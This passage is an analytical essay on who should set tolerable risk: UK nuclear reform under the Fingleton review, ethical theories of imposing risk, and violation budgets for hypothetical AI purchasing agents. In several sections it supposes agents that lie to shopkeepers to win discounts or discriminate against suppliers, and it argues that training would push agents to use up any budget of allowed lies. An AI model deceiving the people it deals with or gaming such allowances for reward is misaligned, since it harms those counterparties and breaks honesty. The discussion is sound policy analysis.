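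The approach still depends on knowing which measures are reasonable, and for the most capable models that knowledge is as new as the rest of AI good practice. It also doesn't set the point at which a danger is too great for anyone to accept. HSE uses its unacceptable band for that. An ALARP duty for advanced AI would need a similar upper limit, which somebody would have to choose.

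## The case for elected government deciding what risk is tolerable

Some people think elected politicians should set the upper limit on risk and decide what counts as tolerable below it. They see it as a political question how much harm some people must put up with so that others get cheaper electricity or easier shopping. They want ministers or Parliament to say openly how much risk the public has to bear, and regulators to apply that decision.

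A minister has a mandate that a company lacks, and voters can take it away. A minister can also weigh benefits that a safety regulator has to ignore. Each reactor at Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in Somerset, should produce about 12 terawatt hours of electricity a year. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) estimates that this could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions from burning gas. An inspector deciding whether the reactor needs another filter cannot count those avoided emissions. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) accepted in 2001 that it would be "quite proper for Government" to consider such matters, even though HSE could not.

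Britain is now trying to apply this view to nuclear power. John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the Office of Fair Trading, led a taskforce on nuclear regulation for the prime minister and reported in November 2025.

### How a duty became a ratchet

Fingleton found that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and he blamed much of this on regulation. He argues that when companies and regulators apply the duty to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), they concentrate on "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable", so the duty sometimes leads them to keep reducing risks for negligible benefit.

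Safety requirements can grow without anyone intending it. A company often finds it cheaper to add a safeguard than to argue with an inspector that it is unnecessary. The safeguard then counts as good practice, and the next plant needs it too. When Hitachi-GE sought approval for a proven reactor design, some inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) objected to the position of its spent fuel pool, citing a 30-centimetre limit on lifting at Sizewell B, which has a fundamentally different design. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp structure. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after a long and expensive argument. Companies that push back can save a lot. The Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months by winning a more proportionate approach to earthquake protection at a new facility.

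Fingleton's main numerical example is a target for radiation. ONR starts from HSE's lower boundary, a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million. It combines this with the linear no-threshold model, the international standard, which assumes that any dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. Under the model, a dose of 1 sievert adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. The yearly dose that matches a risk of 1 in a million is therefore:

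0.000001 / 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts (mSv)

The same calculation gives the risk from other doses:

| Dose | Where it comes from | Added chance of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 mSv | ONR's yearly objective for the public | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.08 mSv | One transatlantic flight | 1 in 250,000 |
| 0.3 mSv | Recommended yearly maximum when planning a single source | 1 in 67,000 |
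| 1 mSv | Yearly legal limit for the public | 1 in 20,000 |
| 2.6 mSv | Average yearly dose in Britain from all sources | 1 in 7,700 |
| 8.3 mSv | Average yearly dose in Cornwall, which has more radon gas | 1 in 2,400 |

The government has since called the 0.02 mSv target "overly conservative" because the average person already receives 2.6 mSv. This argument is weaker than it seems, because almost all of the 2.6 mSv comes from natural radiation, which nobody imposes, and from medical procedures, which benefit the patient. Someone in Cornwall who lives with radon from the rocks under her house has not agreed to accept more radiation from a power station. And if the linear model is right, the table shows that background radiation is fairly dangerous, which is a poor reason to worry less about adding to it.

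Also, 0.02 mSv is the dose below which ONR's inspectors generally stop asking for improvements, not a limit. Fingleton replies that companies and inspectors treat it as a target anyway. His best evidence for a ratchet is that the nuclear regulator lowered its dose objectives in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the danger from radiation had not changed significantly. HSE, by contrast, left its limit for workers at 1 in 1,000 as many jobs became safer. A regulator of purchasing agents could repeat the nuclear regulator's mistake if it tightened its limit whenever the average agent improved, without asking whether the last few unauthorised payments were worth preventing.

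### Fingleton's two remedies

Fingleton's sixth recommendation is that the government define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector. He calls this "a judgement about how society values the benefits and risks of nuclear activity", and says regulators have had to make it because ministers did not. Ministers would also direct regulators to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as being as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), unless there were strong and compelling reasons not to. At present, a company whose risk is already that low must still add any further safeguard that is reasonably practicable.

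The eighth recommendation would replace gross disproportion with an ordinary test of proportionality. Regulators would consider the nature and likelihood of the hazard, how many people it could hurt and how badly, and the cost, time and difficulty of the safeguard. They would also consider official policy guidance and whether the safeguard might prevent a desirable activity. Fingleton notes that other countries do not use gross disproportion, and he cites Lord Mance's criticism of it in *Baker*.

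Fingleton's evidence supports the sixth recommendation better than the eighth. He describes the changes that inspectors suggested for Hitachi-GE's reactor as grossly disproportionate, so the existing test, properly applied, would have ruled them out. He also says that in practice the disproportion factor is 10 at the upper boundary of tolerable risk and 1 at the lower one. Removing the word "gross" would therefore change little for the very low risks he complains about. It would matter most for plants near the upper boundary, where neighbours have the best reason to want a company to spend more than strict cost-benefit analysis would require.

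### A narrower response

The chancellor accepted all 47 recommendations in principle. The detailed plan, published in March in the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), is narrower on both points.

Ministers promised to take responsibility for defining tolerable risk, then gave the work to an independent expert panel that was due to report by June 2026. Regulators would "consider and implement as appropriate" the panel's recommendations. The panel would also advise on whether ministers should issue the direction Fingleton wanted, and the government reserved the right to do more if the result fell short.

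The panel may not change HSE's framework or its numerical boundaries, and the government has ruled out revising the linear no-threshold model. The target is calculated from only two inputs, the boundary of 1 in a million and the model's 5 per cent per sievert, so the result is always 0.02 mSv. The panel can reach a different target only by deciding that the nuclear sector should not derive its targets this way. Its terms allow that, because they include the question of whether HSE's framework is an appropriate basis for numerical targets in the nuclear sector.

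Fingleton wanted a new test for gross disproportion, whereas the government said it would define the existing one in legislation. It promised to consult industry and trade unions first and not to reduce anyone's protection. A definition might be useful, because the government's summary reverses the test. In the summary, employers must take a measure provided that the *benefit* is not grossly disproportionate to the cost.

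Another of the government's plans is hard to reconcile with the idea that ministers should make the political judgement. It intends to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth in its work. Fingleton argued that regulators could not weigh such benefits in individual decisions, so the government should consider them when it set the general standard. If ONR weighs them case by case, unelected officials will decide how much risk a neighbour should bear for the sake of growth. Paul Fyfe of ONR seemed content to leave the larger choice to politicians in his evidence to the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee for *Revisiting the nuclear roadmap* (2026). "Ultimately," he told MPs, "what we regulate is a matter for the Government to decide."

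### Waiting for the definition

Ministers have been slow to decide. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had progressed significantly by the end of September. The new risk definitions were more than 90 days late. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published the panel's findings or the consultation on gross disproportion that it promised for the summer. It had hoped to finalise any changes by the end of the year.

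The government announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill in the King's Speech in May 2026, but its contents are uncertain. White & Case's *What proposed reforms could mean for new nuclear in the UK* (2026) describes the bill as the means of carrying out Fingleton's recommendations. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* lists the changes on tolerability and proportionality only among those that the bill might include. The government still plans to complete the overhaul by the end of 2027, according to Bradstock's *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (2026).

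ONR is revising the principles its inspectors use to judge safety cases. It consulted the public from 27 July to 18 September and expects to publish the final version in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). The panel's findings were supposed to guide this revision, but the definitions were still overdue when the consultation closed. Fingleton complained that regulators had been filling a gap left by ministers, and ONR may have to do so again.

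### The American proposal

The United States has moved faster. On 15 July 2026, its Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a proposed rule that would abolish the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). ALARA is the radiation version of ALARP, and American regulators have used it for 50 years. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) explains that the maximum doses would stay the same, and a "graded approach" would require stricter precautions as workers' doses came closer to them. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the rule would also let some workers receive higher doses in special circumstances.

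The proposal would largely remove the duty to do better than the limit, leaving little more than the limit itself. If Britain did the same, a nuclear plant could lawfully expose a neighbour to 1 mSv a year, 50 times ONR's objective. The NRC expects its remaining standards and the industry's habits to keep doses from rising towards the limits.

Supporters mostly complain that ALARA is vague. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, told Brumfiel that it was "a fair idea" but that in practice it forced companies to adopt increasingly strict measures, partly because people disagree about what is reasonable. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects little change at existing large reactors but thinks clearer rules will help companies designing small ones. The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, also wants the regulation of very low doses to change. It says that controlling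 tiny doses from planned human activities while ignoring those from food and flights is a "double standard" (World Nuclear News, *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry*, 2026).

Critics think the NRC is moving in the wrong direction. Webb (2026), in *Radiation Protection*, argues that the existing standards underestimate the risks to workers and the public and should be much tighter. Unions, public health bodies and environmental groups in several countries are urging their governments not to follow the American example.

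Both sides appeal to science, as did President Trump when he ordered the NRC in 2025 to "adopt science-based radiation limits". Research can give a disputed estimate of the harm from 1 mSv, but it can't determine whether a neighbour should accept that harm so that data centres have enough electricity. Nieh says the standards for exposure are not changing, and British ministers say their reforms are "not deregulation". If ministers and officials insist that nobody will bear more risk, they have not asked the public to accept any, and so they lose the main advantage of leaving the decision to elected leaders.

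### When the government wants the reactors

The government that decides how much nuclear risk is tolerable also wants more nuclear power. Bradstock reports that Britain plans to quadruple its nuclear output to 24 gigawatts by 2050. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the reforms rest on assumption rather than evidence and play down safety risks. They suspect that military needs are part of the reason, because civil nuclear power helps sustain the industry that builds Britain's nuclear submarines.

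Fingleton knew about this conflict of interest. He considered moving ONR under the energy department, heard concerns that this would weaken its independence because the department promotes nuclear power, and made no recommendation. Yet he named the same department, along with the Ministry of Defence and the Department for Work and Pensions, as an owner of the definition of tolerable risk. The concern about independence also applies to letting the department help define the standard that ONR applies.

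Politicians can also put pressure on a regulator without changing the standard. *Fingleton Review Comment*, from the think tank Policy Exchange, identifies a problem in the prime minister's instructions to nuclear regulators, which asked them to be "active enablers of progress" while keeping their individual decisions independent. The chancellor then asked regulators and companies how they were dealing with excessive risk aversion. In November 2026 they sent a joint reply calling for urgent reform, the first time they had responded together, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor’s call* (2026). Cooperation may well prevent pointless delays. But a person living beside a planned reactor could fairly wonder whether a regulator that writes joint letters with the industry will be willing to refuse it permission.

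Stop Sizewell C, a campaign against the new Suffolk power station, disputes that there is much to fix. Its *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) says that nuclear regulation is already generally proportionate.

Supporters of political control can reply that regulators were never neutral. A dose target of 0.02 mSv raises the cost of electricity for millions of people who had no say in it. MPs can question a minister about the target and voters can remove her, but they have much less power over a technical committee. This argument is good in principle, but few people will vote on the basis of a radiation target. Keir Starmer and Rachel Reeves, the prime minister and chancellor who began the reforms, had left those posts by September, before anyone had published a definition of gross disproportion for them to defend. If ministers set that definition through secondary legislation,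 as they plan to, Parliament will usually be able to reject their wording but not amend it.

Supporters also stress that delay can do harm. Mustafa Latif-Aramesh, a member of Fingleton's taskforce, told MPs that "there is also a risk in not doing anything", because Britain needs nuclear power for its energy supply and its defence. Delaying AI agents can do harm too. Suppose 200 companies want to run purchasing agents, each of which would make 100 unauthorised payments a year. Together, the agents would do £10 million of harm a year but save customers time worth £300 million. A rule that held them back for a year would cost far more than it saved. But the customers would get the £300 million, while shops would bear part of the £10 million loss. Comparing the totals doesn't settle whether the shops should have to bear it, and a government could let the agents operate but make the companies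 compensate the shops.

The risk of bias is smaller if ministers set the standard in advance, publish their reasons, and leave individual cases to a regulator they cannot overrule. They would then choose the standard before knowing which company it would help. It would also be better if the department responsible for attracting AI investment did not write the first draft of the standard.

### What people say about AI risk

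Ministers could also find out what risk the public is willing to accept. Surveys show that people want the state involved. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 people in the UK by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, and 88 per cent thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. These answers support giving somebody the power to impose a limit, but they don't show whether people would accept a 1 in 200 chance of an unauthorised payment.

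Longer exercises have concentrated on rules and principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions. They contributed 1,127 statements. In 2024 Belgium asked 60 randomly chosen citizens to spend three weekends developing recommendations on European AI policy. Neither exercise set a tolerable rate of harm, but similar ones could help a government decide what should count as a violation, which is a large part of setting a budget.

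If a survey asked people directly for a number, their answers would depend on the wording. The survey could say that the purchasing agent makes 100 unauthorised payments a year, that it completes 99.99 per cent of its tasks without one, or that a typical customer has a 1 in 200 chance of suffering one each year. All three are accurate, but the second sounds much safer than the third. A survey respondent sees only one version and has a minute to consider it, whereas members of a citizens' assembly could compare all three and question the company's engineers.

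But sixty people have no mandate to bind everyone else. A random sample would also contain many more shoppers than shopkeepers, so a government would have to consult shopkeepers separately. An assembly can still act as a check on a minister who has reasons to prefer a loose limit. The government could ask it whether the company should spend £90,000 a year to cut unauthorised payments from 100 to 20, and publish the answer. If the assembly said yes and the minister still allowed 100, she would have to explain why.

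## The case that some violations may not be budgeted at all

On this view, some violations may not be budgeted at all, because benefits to some people do not by themselves justify wrongs to others. No company, regulator or majority may set a number above zero for them. Suppose a minister consulted a citizens' assembly, published her reasons, and allowed each purchasing agent to lie to ten shopkeepers a year because the lies won discounts for thousands of customers. She would still have permitted something she had no right to permit. A shopkeeper could object that other people's savings are no reason to deceive him, and neither a better vote nor a smaller number would answer that objection.

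Anyone who holds this view has to explain which violations it covers. If it covered every harm an agent might cause, the same reasoning would rule out driving, flying and most other useful activities. Philosophers of risk have spent several decades on the underlying question of when one person may endanger another.

### A right not to be exposed to risk

In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total expected harm. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that a large enough gain for one person can then justify any loss to another. His example is a gas leak at a chemical factory. The managers can either send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90 per cent chance of dying in an explosion, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected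 deaths and releasing the gas means ten, but Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to put nearly all the danger on one man. Many people would send him anyway, but they would probably want his agreement first, and a calculation of expected deaths gives them no reason to ask for it.

A right never to face any risk from other people would be too strong, because nobody could drive in a town where anyone else lived. The right could perhaps lapse below some probability, such as 1 in a million, but Hansson, following the philosopher Robert Nozick, argues that a theory of rights gives no basis for choosing the cut-off. If stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, the theory has no minimum harm, and it has no obvious minimum probability either.

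Hansson therefore starts with a right not to be exposed by other people to a risk of damage to one's health or property, which other considerations can override. He tries out a series of rules for when they can. Requiring only a greater benefit to somebody is too weak, for the reason he gives against cost-benefit analysis. Requiring a greater benefit to the exposed person is too strict, because people gain nothing from most strangers' car journeys and could forbid them all. He then allows people to exchange the same risk, so drivers may endanger one another. But people also exchange different risks. For example, someone may live beside a factory whose products she never buys, and buy from another factory that endangers someone else. So he widens the rule to any social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Finally, he requires the system to be equitable, since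 otherwise a protected upper class could leave all the dangerous work to people who were barely better off than they would be outside society.

Under Hansson's final rule, a company has to justify exposing each person to its agent, and can't just show that the agent is worth having. The rule's weakness is that nobody has worked out who gains and who loses from a whole society's exchange of risks. A company could always tell a shopkeeper that she comes out ahead overall, and she couldn't check.

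### Could each person reasonably reject the rule?

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed a more exact test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). His theory, contractualism, holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. People compare their objections one at a time and may not add them together. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between killing one man and letting ten million people suffer slight discomfort. The man's objection to dying is much stronger than any one person's objection to discomfort, so killing him is wrong however many people would benefit, even if a majority voted for it.

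Risk complicates the test because someone has to decide when to compare the objections. In 1998 Scanlon favoured judging a rule *ex post*, by its effects once chance has determined who is harmed. If a rule permits air travel, falling debris will eventually injure someone. That person can object to the full injury, even though nobody yet knows who it will be. The injury is worse than having to do without flights, so the rule fails, as do the rules that permit most other useful activities.

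Johann Frick argued in 2015 for judging *ex ante*, by each person's prospects before chance has picked anyone. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. The *ex post* test selects the first, because the second would kill about 1,000 children and death is worse than a paralysed leg. Frick selects the second, because a parent thinking only of one child would choose it. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine gives each child an expected value of 8 and the second 9.99. A doctor could tell every family, including the bereaved ones, that the choice had been the best for their own child. Scanlon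 has since changed his position and credited Frick's argument.

Rüger finds the argument seductive but thinks it makes too much depend on what the decision-maker happens to know. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is weaker. The villain will either shoot the hostage in the weak box, who will die, or shoot at the other 25, who will survive with disfigurements that reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that one hostage, Zeta, is in the weak box, contractualists protect her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. Each then has a higher expected well-being if the villain shoots at that box (about 9.62, against 9.52), so Frick's test favours the killing. Rüger can't see why making the glass opaque should change whether the killing is justified.

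A company could exploit the same feature. Suppose again that all 100 unauthorised payments fall on 20 customers with an unusual type of bank account. Until someone checks the logs, each of the 20,000 customers can expect to lose £2.50 a year, which is a small price for a useful service. Once someone checks, those 20 customers can expect to lose £2,500 each. If the company relied on prospects alone, it could justify its budget to everyone only by leaving the logs unchecked. Frick partly answers this, because he excuses ignorance only when finding out would take more money or effort than is justifiable, and a company can easily search its own logs.

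*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the choice between the two tests as a dilemma, because *ex post* objections make most public policy hard to justify, while a purely *ex ante* test is hard to distinguish from cost-benefit analysis. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with. Compensation can also narrow the gap, as the purchasing agent example shows.

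### Customers and strangers

Suppose the agent saves each of its 20,000 customers £150 worth of time a year. A budget of 100 unauthorised payments gives each customer a 1 in 200 chance of losing £500, an average loss of £2.50. Everyone chose to sign up, faces the same small risk and shares the benefit. Before anyone knows who will lose money, no customer has a good reason to reject that budget.

Judged by results, 100 customers do have a reason to object. Each loses £500 and gains £150, so each ends up £350 worse off, while a ban would cost any one customer only £150. Endörfer argues that compensation can remove this objection. A refund of more than £200 would make a victim's loss smaller than the £150 a ban would cost. A victim could still object, because refunding all 100 people in full would cost only £2.50 per customer. The company now refunds only two-fifths of the money. To justify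 its budget on this test, it would have to find and repay the customers who never noticed their losses.

Now suppose the payments come from people who have never used the agent, because customers' records sometimes contain somebody else's card details. A million people are at risk, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing £500. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends sorting people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or decide on it, and looking for troubling combinations of these roles. In the first case the customers had all three roles to some degree. Here the strangers are only exposed, while the company benefits and decides.

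The totals are the same in both cases, with £50,000 of harm and £3 million of benefit, so a cost-benefit analysis gives the same result for both. Shrader-Frechette (1991) points out in *Risk and Rationality* that such an analysis rests on a value judgement that the size of the costs and benefits matters more than who gets them. She also warns that past risks may have been imposed on unwilling victims, which gives another reason to doubt HSE's comparisons with everyday risks. In a poll she cites, only 10 to 12 per cent of Americans said they would voluntarily live within a mile of a nuclear power plant or hazardous waste site. Campaigners against such sites complain that industry imposes the danger without their free, informed consent. Shrader-Frechette does not agree with them on everything, but she argues that ordinary people are often more rational about imposed risks than experts assume.

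Consent can't be the whole answer, however. If the company needed the agreement of all one million strangers, any one of them could stop the agent, and Hansson points out that people with such vetoes would all block each other. The remaining arguments give these results:

| Argument | Could it justify the budget to customers? | Could it justify the budget to strangers? |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit exceeds total harm | Yes | Yes |
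| Hansson's final rule | Yes, if they get a fair share of the benefit | Only as part of a fair exchange of risks that benefits them too |
| Contractualism, judged by prospects | Yes | Probably |
| Contractualism, judged by results | Only with refunds | Only with refunds |

A stranger's average loss is 5p a year, tiny beside the £150 a customer would lose under a ban. But the stranger gets nothing in return, even before anyone knows who the victims are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar objection from Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and has no use for aeroplanes. It suggests that Jeb does benefit from living in a society where people can pursue their own goals, even if some of those goals endanger him slightly. This is close to Hansson's idea of a system of exchanged risks, and just as hard to check.

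Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, would give the strangers firmer protection. He argues that regulators should permit a risky activity only if nobody can expect to be worse off because of it. A regulator could meet this standard by requiring stricter safeguards, or by making the company pass some of the benefit to the people at risk, where an average of 5p each would be enough.

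Paying a million people 5p costs £50,000, the same as refunding £500 to each of the 100 victims. Someone who cares only about average prospects has no reason to prefer either scheme. Endörfer calls this callous. In his version, Jeb loses an arm to falling debris, and the airlines tell him that the 50 cents they paid him beforehand settles the matter. Endörfer is surely right that the victims should get the money. A budget for mistaken payments by strangers can then be legitimate, provided the company refunds every victim in full and does not make them prove that it was careless.

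A refund cannot compensate a patient who has died. The prescription agent could kill about ten patients a year and stay within HSE's broadly acceptable band. If it only saved patients a trip to the pharmacy, Endörfer's *ex post* test would forbid it, because no one's convenience is comparable to a death. If human pharmacists would have killed 15, the test could permit it, because the objections to using the agent and to banning it would be equally serious, and more people would object to the ban. Endörfer uses similar reasoning to explain why ambulances may break traffic rules.

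His test is awkward, though, because it counts a harm as foreseeable only if someone is nearly certain to suffer it. If the purchasing agent exposed 1,000 strangers to its 1 in 10,000 risk, it would probably harm none of them, and the test would not require a ban. If it exposed a million, the test would require a ban unless the company paid refunds. A company could therefore weaken the objection by dividing its business among a thousand small operators, even though each stranger would face the same risk.

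### Accidents and wrongs

The violations discussed so far have been losses that nobody wanted. Accidents at chemical plants are also unintended and hinder the operator's plans, and the comparison with process safety depends on this similarity. But an agent that deceives a shopkeeper, or turns down a supplier because of the owner's ethnicity, does something wrong even if the victim loses no money.

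Contractualists can mark the difference by separating objections to the burdens an activity imposes on people from objections to the kind of conduct it is. Endörfer, who draws on the philosopher Rahul Kumar for this distinction, imagines a rule that lets anyone aim a six-chambered gun loaded with five bullets at another person's legs, pull the trigger once, and pay full compensation for any injury. People could reject that rule however large the payment. They could also reject rules permitting conduct that is discriminatory, stigmatising, unfair or a threat to their autonomy, whatever the size of the risk. Otherwise compensation would become, in a phrase he takes from Peter Railton, "nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends".

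Deception arguably belongs on the list, because a person who agrees to a sale after hearing a lie has not really made the choice herself. If so, promising refunds cannot justify a budget for lies. xAI's published limit on dishonesty would then be the wrong kind of rule, as well as too loose.

It may also be impossible to compensate victims of discrimination individually. Hansson describes a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 people from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent. About 15 people fall ill, ten of whom would have done so anyway, and nobody can tell which. Suppose an agent that chooses suppliers has a bias that raises its rejection rate for 1,000 minority-owned firms from 10 per cent to 15 per cent. An auditor could detect the bias from the total, but none of the 150 rejected firms could show that it was one of the 50 rejected because of the bias.

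People disagree about whether an AI system's deception is a wrong of this kind or a malfunction. One argument for calling it a malfunction is that the company did not decide to lie to the shopkeeper and may learn about the lie from a log weeks later. Nobody has shown that the agent has intentions for which it could deserve blame. To the engineers, the lie is like a leaking valve, a fault they can make less frequent but can't eliminate. On this view, they should control lies as they control other hazards, and it is permissible to set a limit on how many are allowed.

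The opposite case starts with the shopkeeper. An AI system acting for the company told her something false to get her to lower her price. If a human buyer had said it, the company could not have called it a malfunction. The law does not always require proof of intent either. In Britain, for example, a victim of direct discrimination does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

Neither answer fits every violation, and a better guide is whether the violation itself produces the benefit. If the agent orders printer paper twice by mistake, nobody gains from the error, so it is reasonable to treat it as an accident. A chemical plant likewise gains nothing from an explosion, however many the regulator tolerates. But if the agent invents a cheaper offer from a rival shop, the lie earns the discount. Training that rewards discounts will then tend to encourage lying, and a budget makes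 this worse. Because training doesn't penalize violations within the budget, the agent will learn to use them wherever they earn reward, much as Li and colleagues' running robots used up their extra allowance. An allowance of ten lies a year would work much like an instruction to find the ten most profitable ones.

This test requires the company to find out why each violation happened. An AI system may give a false delivery date because it misread a web page or because it has learned to tell shops whatever closes the deal, and a count of violations doesn't distinguish between the two.

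### Permitting violations and predicting them

The most serious objection to a limit of zero is that no useful system can meet it. To have a 99 per cent chance of completing 1,000,000 tasks without a single lie, the purchasing agent could lie in no more than about 1 task in 100 million. Fried (2015) makes the general objection to contractualism in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, arguing that many contractualist principles are aggregation under another name, and that the others work only in a few odd cases and would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risky conduct. A company told to allow no lies would therefore have to withdraw its agent or hide the rate it accepts, for example by announcing zero tolerance for deception while its engineers quietly decided what measured rate was good enough for release.

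Defenders of a zero limit can reply that predicting a violation is different from permitting it. A retailer with 1,000 clerks can predict that a few will steal this year, and may include the expected loss in its accounts, but it hasn't permitted any of the thefts. A manager who catches a clerk stealing will stop him even if thefts are still below the forecast.

Two cases from the philosopher Frances Kamm, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, show the same difference. In the first, a city lets its ambulances speed, knowing that this will save five patients for every pedestrian it kills. In the second, the city also forbids drivers to brake for a pedestrian in front of them whenever stopping would mean that the five patients die. Many people accept the first policy and reject the second, although the numbers are the same. For an agent, the equivalent of braking is using a monitor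 to stop a lie before it is sent. A company with a budget of ten lies could let the fourth one through, but a company that has only predicted ten lies has to stop it.

The distinction also affects what the company owes afterwards. Hansson says that when there is good reason to expose someone to a risk, her right is overridden but not cancelled, which suggests that the company still owes her something if the harm occurs. A prompt refund may be enough for a mistaken payment within a legitimate budget. But the company had no justification for a lie, so it owes the shopkeeper an admission that it wronged her as well as her money back, and it should correct whatever rewarded the lie.

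An accurate forecast doesn't excuse violations either. If a company predicted that its AI system would tell ten lies and it told ten, the company knew what would happen, and how much blame it deserves depends on what it did with that knowledge. Britain's Equality Act 2010 takes roughly this approach to discrimination by human staff. It gives employers no annual allowance, but an employer has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent the discrimination.

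The comparison with staff is weak in one respect, because a clerk who steals makes his own choice and takes much of the blame for it. If an agent can't be blamed, the company's decision to release it is the last one a responsible person makes, and releasing it while expecting ten lies looks more like permitting them. So somebody still has to decide what predicted rate of lying is too high for the agent to operate at all. That limit would be above zero, which concedes part of Fried's point. But it would be a condition for running the agent, not an allowance to use up, and every lie would still be a breach even if the rate stayed below the limit.

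The company can sometimes avoid the problem by giving the agent less to do. If the agent lies when it haggles, the company can make it pay the listed price and leave haggling to a person. Customers would lose some discounts but keep most of the time savings.

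## Whether a fixed limit and a cost test come to the same thing

For ordinary losses such as mistaken payments, a limit on the number of violations and an ALARP duty can make a company do the same thing. The company has to install the second check, the AI system that reviews every payment, whether a regulator allows the purchasing agent 20 unauthorised payments a year or an inspector applies a disproportion factor of 3. The regulator chooses how many violations to allow, and the inspector chooses how much it is worth spending to prevent one. Under certain conditions these choices are mathematically the same, and the two sides would then disagree mostly about presentation, but several of those conditions fail for AI agents.

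### Turning a limit into a price

The constrained problem asks for the policy π with the highest expected reward, E[R], among those whose expected violations, E[C], stay within the limit d. The standard way to solve it is to write the Lagrangian, which moves the limit into the objective:

L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

The multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, is the amount subtracted from L for each violation above d and added for each one short of it. Because the term λd is the same for every policy, an agent that maximises L for a fixed λ is maximising its reward minus λ for every violation, with no limit on the number of violations.

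A policy that keeps within the limit has no net penalty, so for any λ, the highest value of L is at least as large as the best reward available within the limit. A solver looks for the λ that minimizes this upper bound. The remaining difference between the bound and the best reward is the duality gap. If the gap is zero, the λ that achieves it is the shadow price, roughly the reward lost by allowing one fewer violation.

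Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proved that there is no duality gap for a broad class of these problems "under appropriate conditions". Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved the same for reinforcement learning under two conditions. Rewards and costs must be bounded, and at least one policy must meet every limit with some margin (Slater's condition).

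The proof works because an agent can mix policies. If one policy earns a reward of 100 with 40 violations and another earns 60 with 20, an agent that chooses between them by coin toss averages a reward of 80 with 30 violations. The best reward at a limit of 30 must therefore be at least 80. This means that a graph of the best reward against the limit never dips below a straight line between two of its points, and its slope at each point gives the penalty per violation that matches the limit there. Paternain and colleagues conclude that limits and penalties offer the same set of best trade-offs, though they warn that the relationship between a particular limit and its penalty "is not trivial".

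### The price implied by a budget

The second check costs £90,000 a year and prevents 80 of the 100 unauthorised payments, which is £1,125 for each one prevented. Suppose it is the only safeguard available, and the company is charged λ for every unauthorised payment. The company would pay 100λ without the check and £90,000 + 20λ with it, so the check is worthwhile when λ is above £1,125. A regulator who knows these costs and sets a budget of 20 unauthorised payments is acting as if preventing a £500 loss were worth at least £1,125, a disproportion factor of at least 2.25. A regulator who allows all 100 is acting as if preventing that loss were worth at most £1,125.

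Because the company either installs the check or doesn't, its decision gives only a bound on the price. Budgets of 20, 50 and 99 all force it to install the check, as do factors of 2.3, 3 and 10. Having more safeguards to choose from narrows the range, but often not by much. Asking customers to confirm recurring charges would cut the number to 40, at £250 for each payment prevented. Adding the second check would prevent more, at about £2,813 each. A budget of 40 would then imply a price between £250 and £2,813, or a factor between 0.5 and 5.6.

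The implied price also depends on what safeguards cost. If the second check fell to £9,000 a year, a budget of 20 would imply a price of only £112.50 or more, even though nobody had changed their mind about the harm. A low implied price can mean that a violation is cheap to prevent, so it is weak evidence of how bad the violation is.

### Outcomes that no price will produce

With both safeguards available, the company has four options:

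| Safeguards | Unauthorised payments a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | £0 |
| Confirming recurring charges | 40 | £15,000 |
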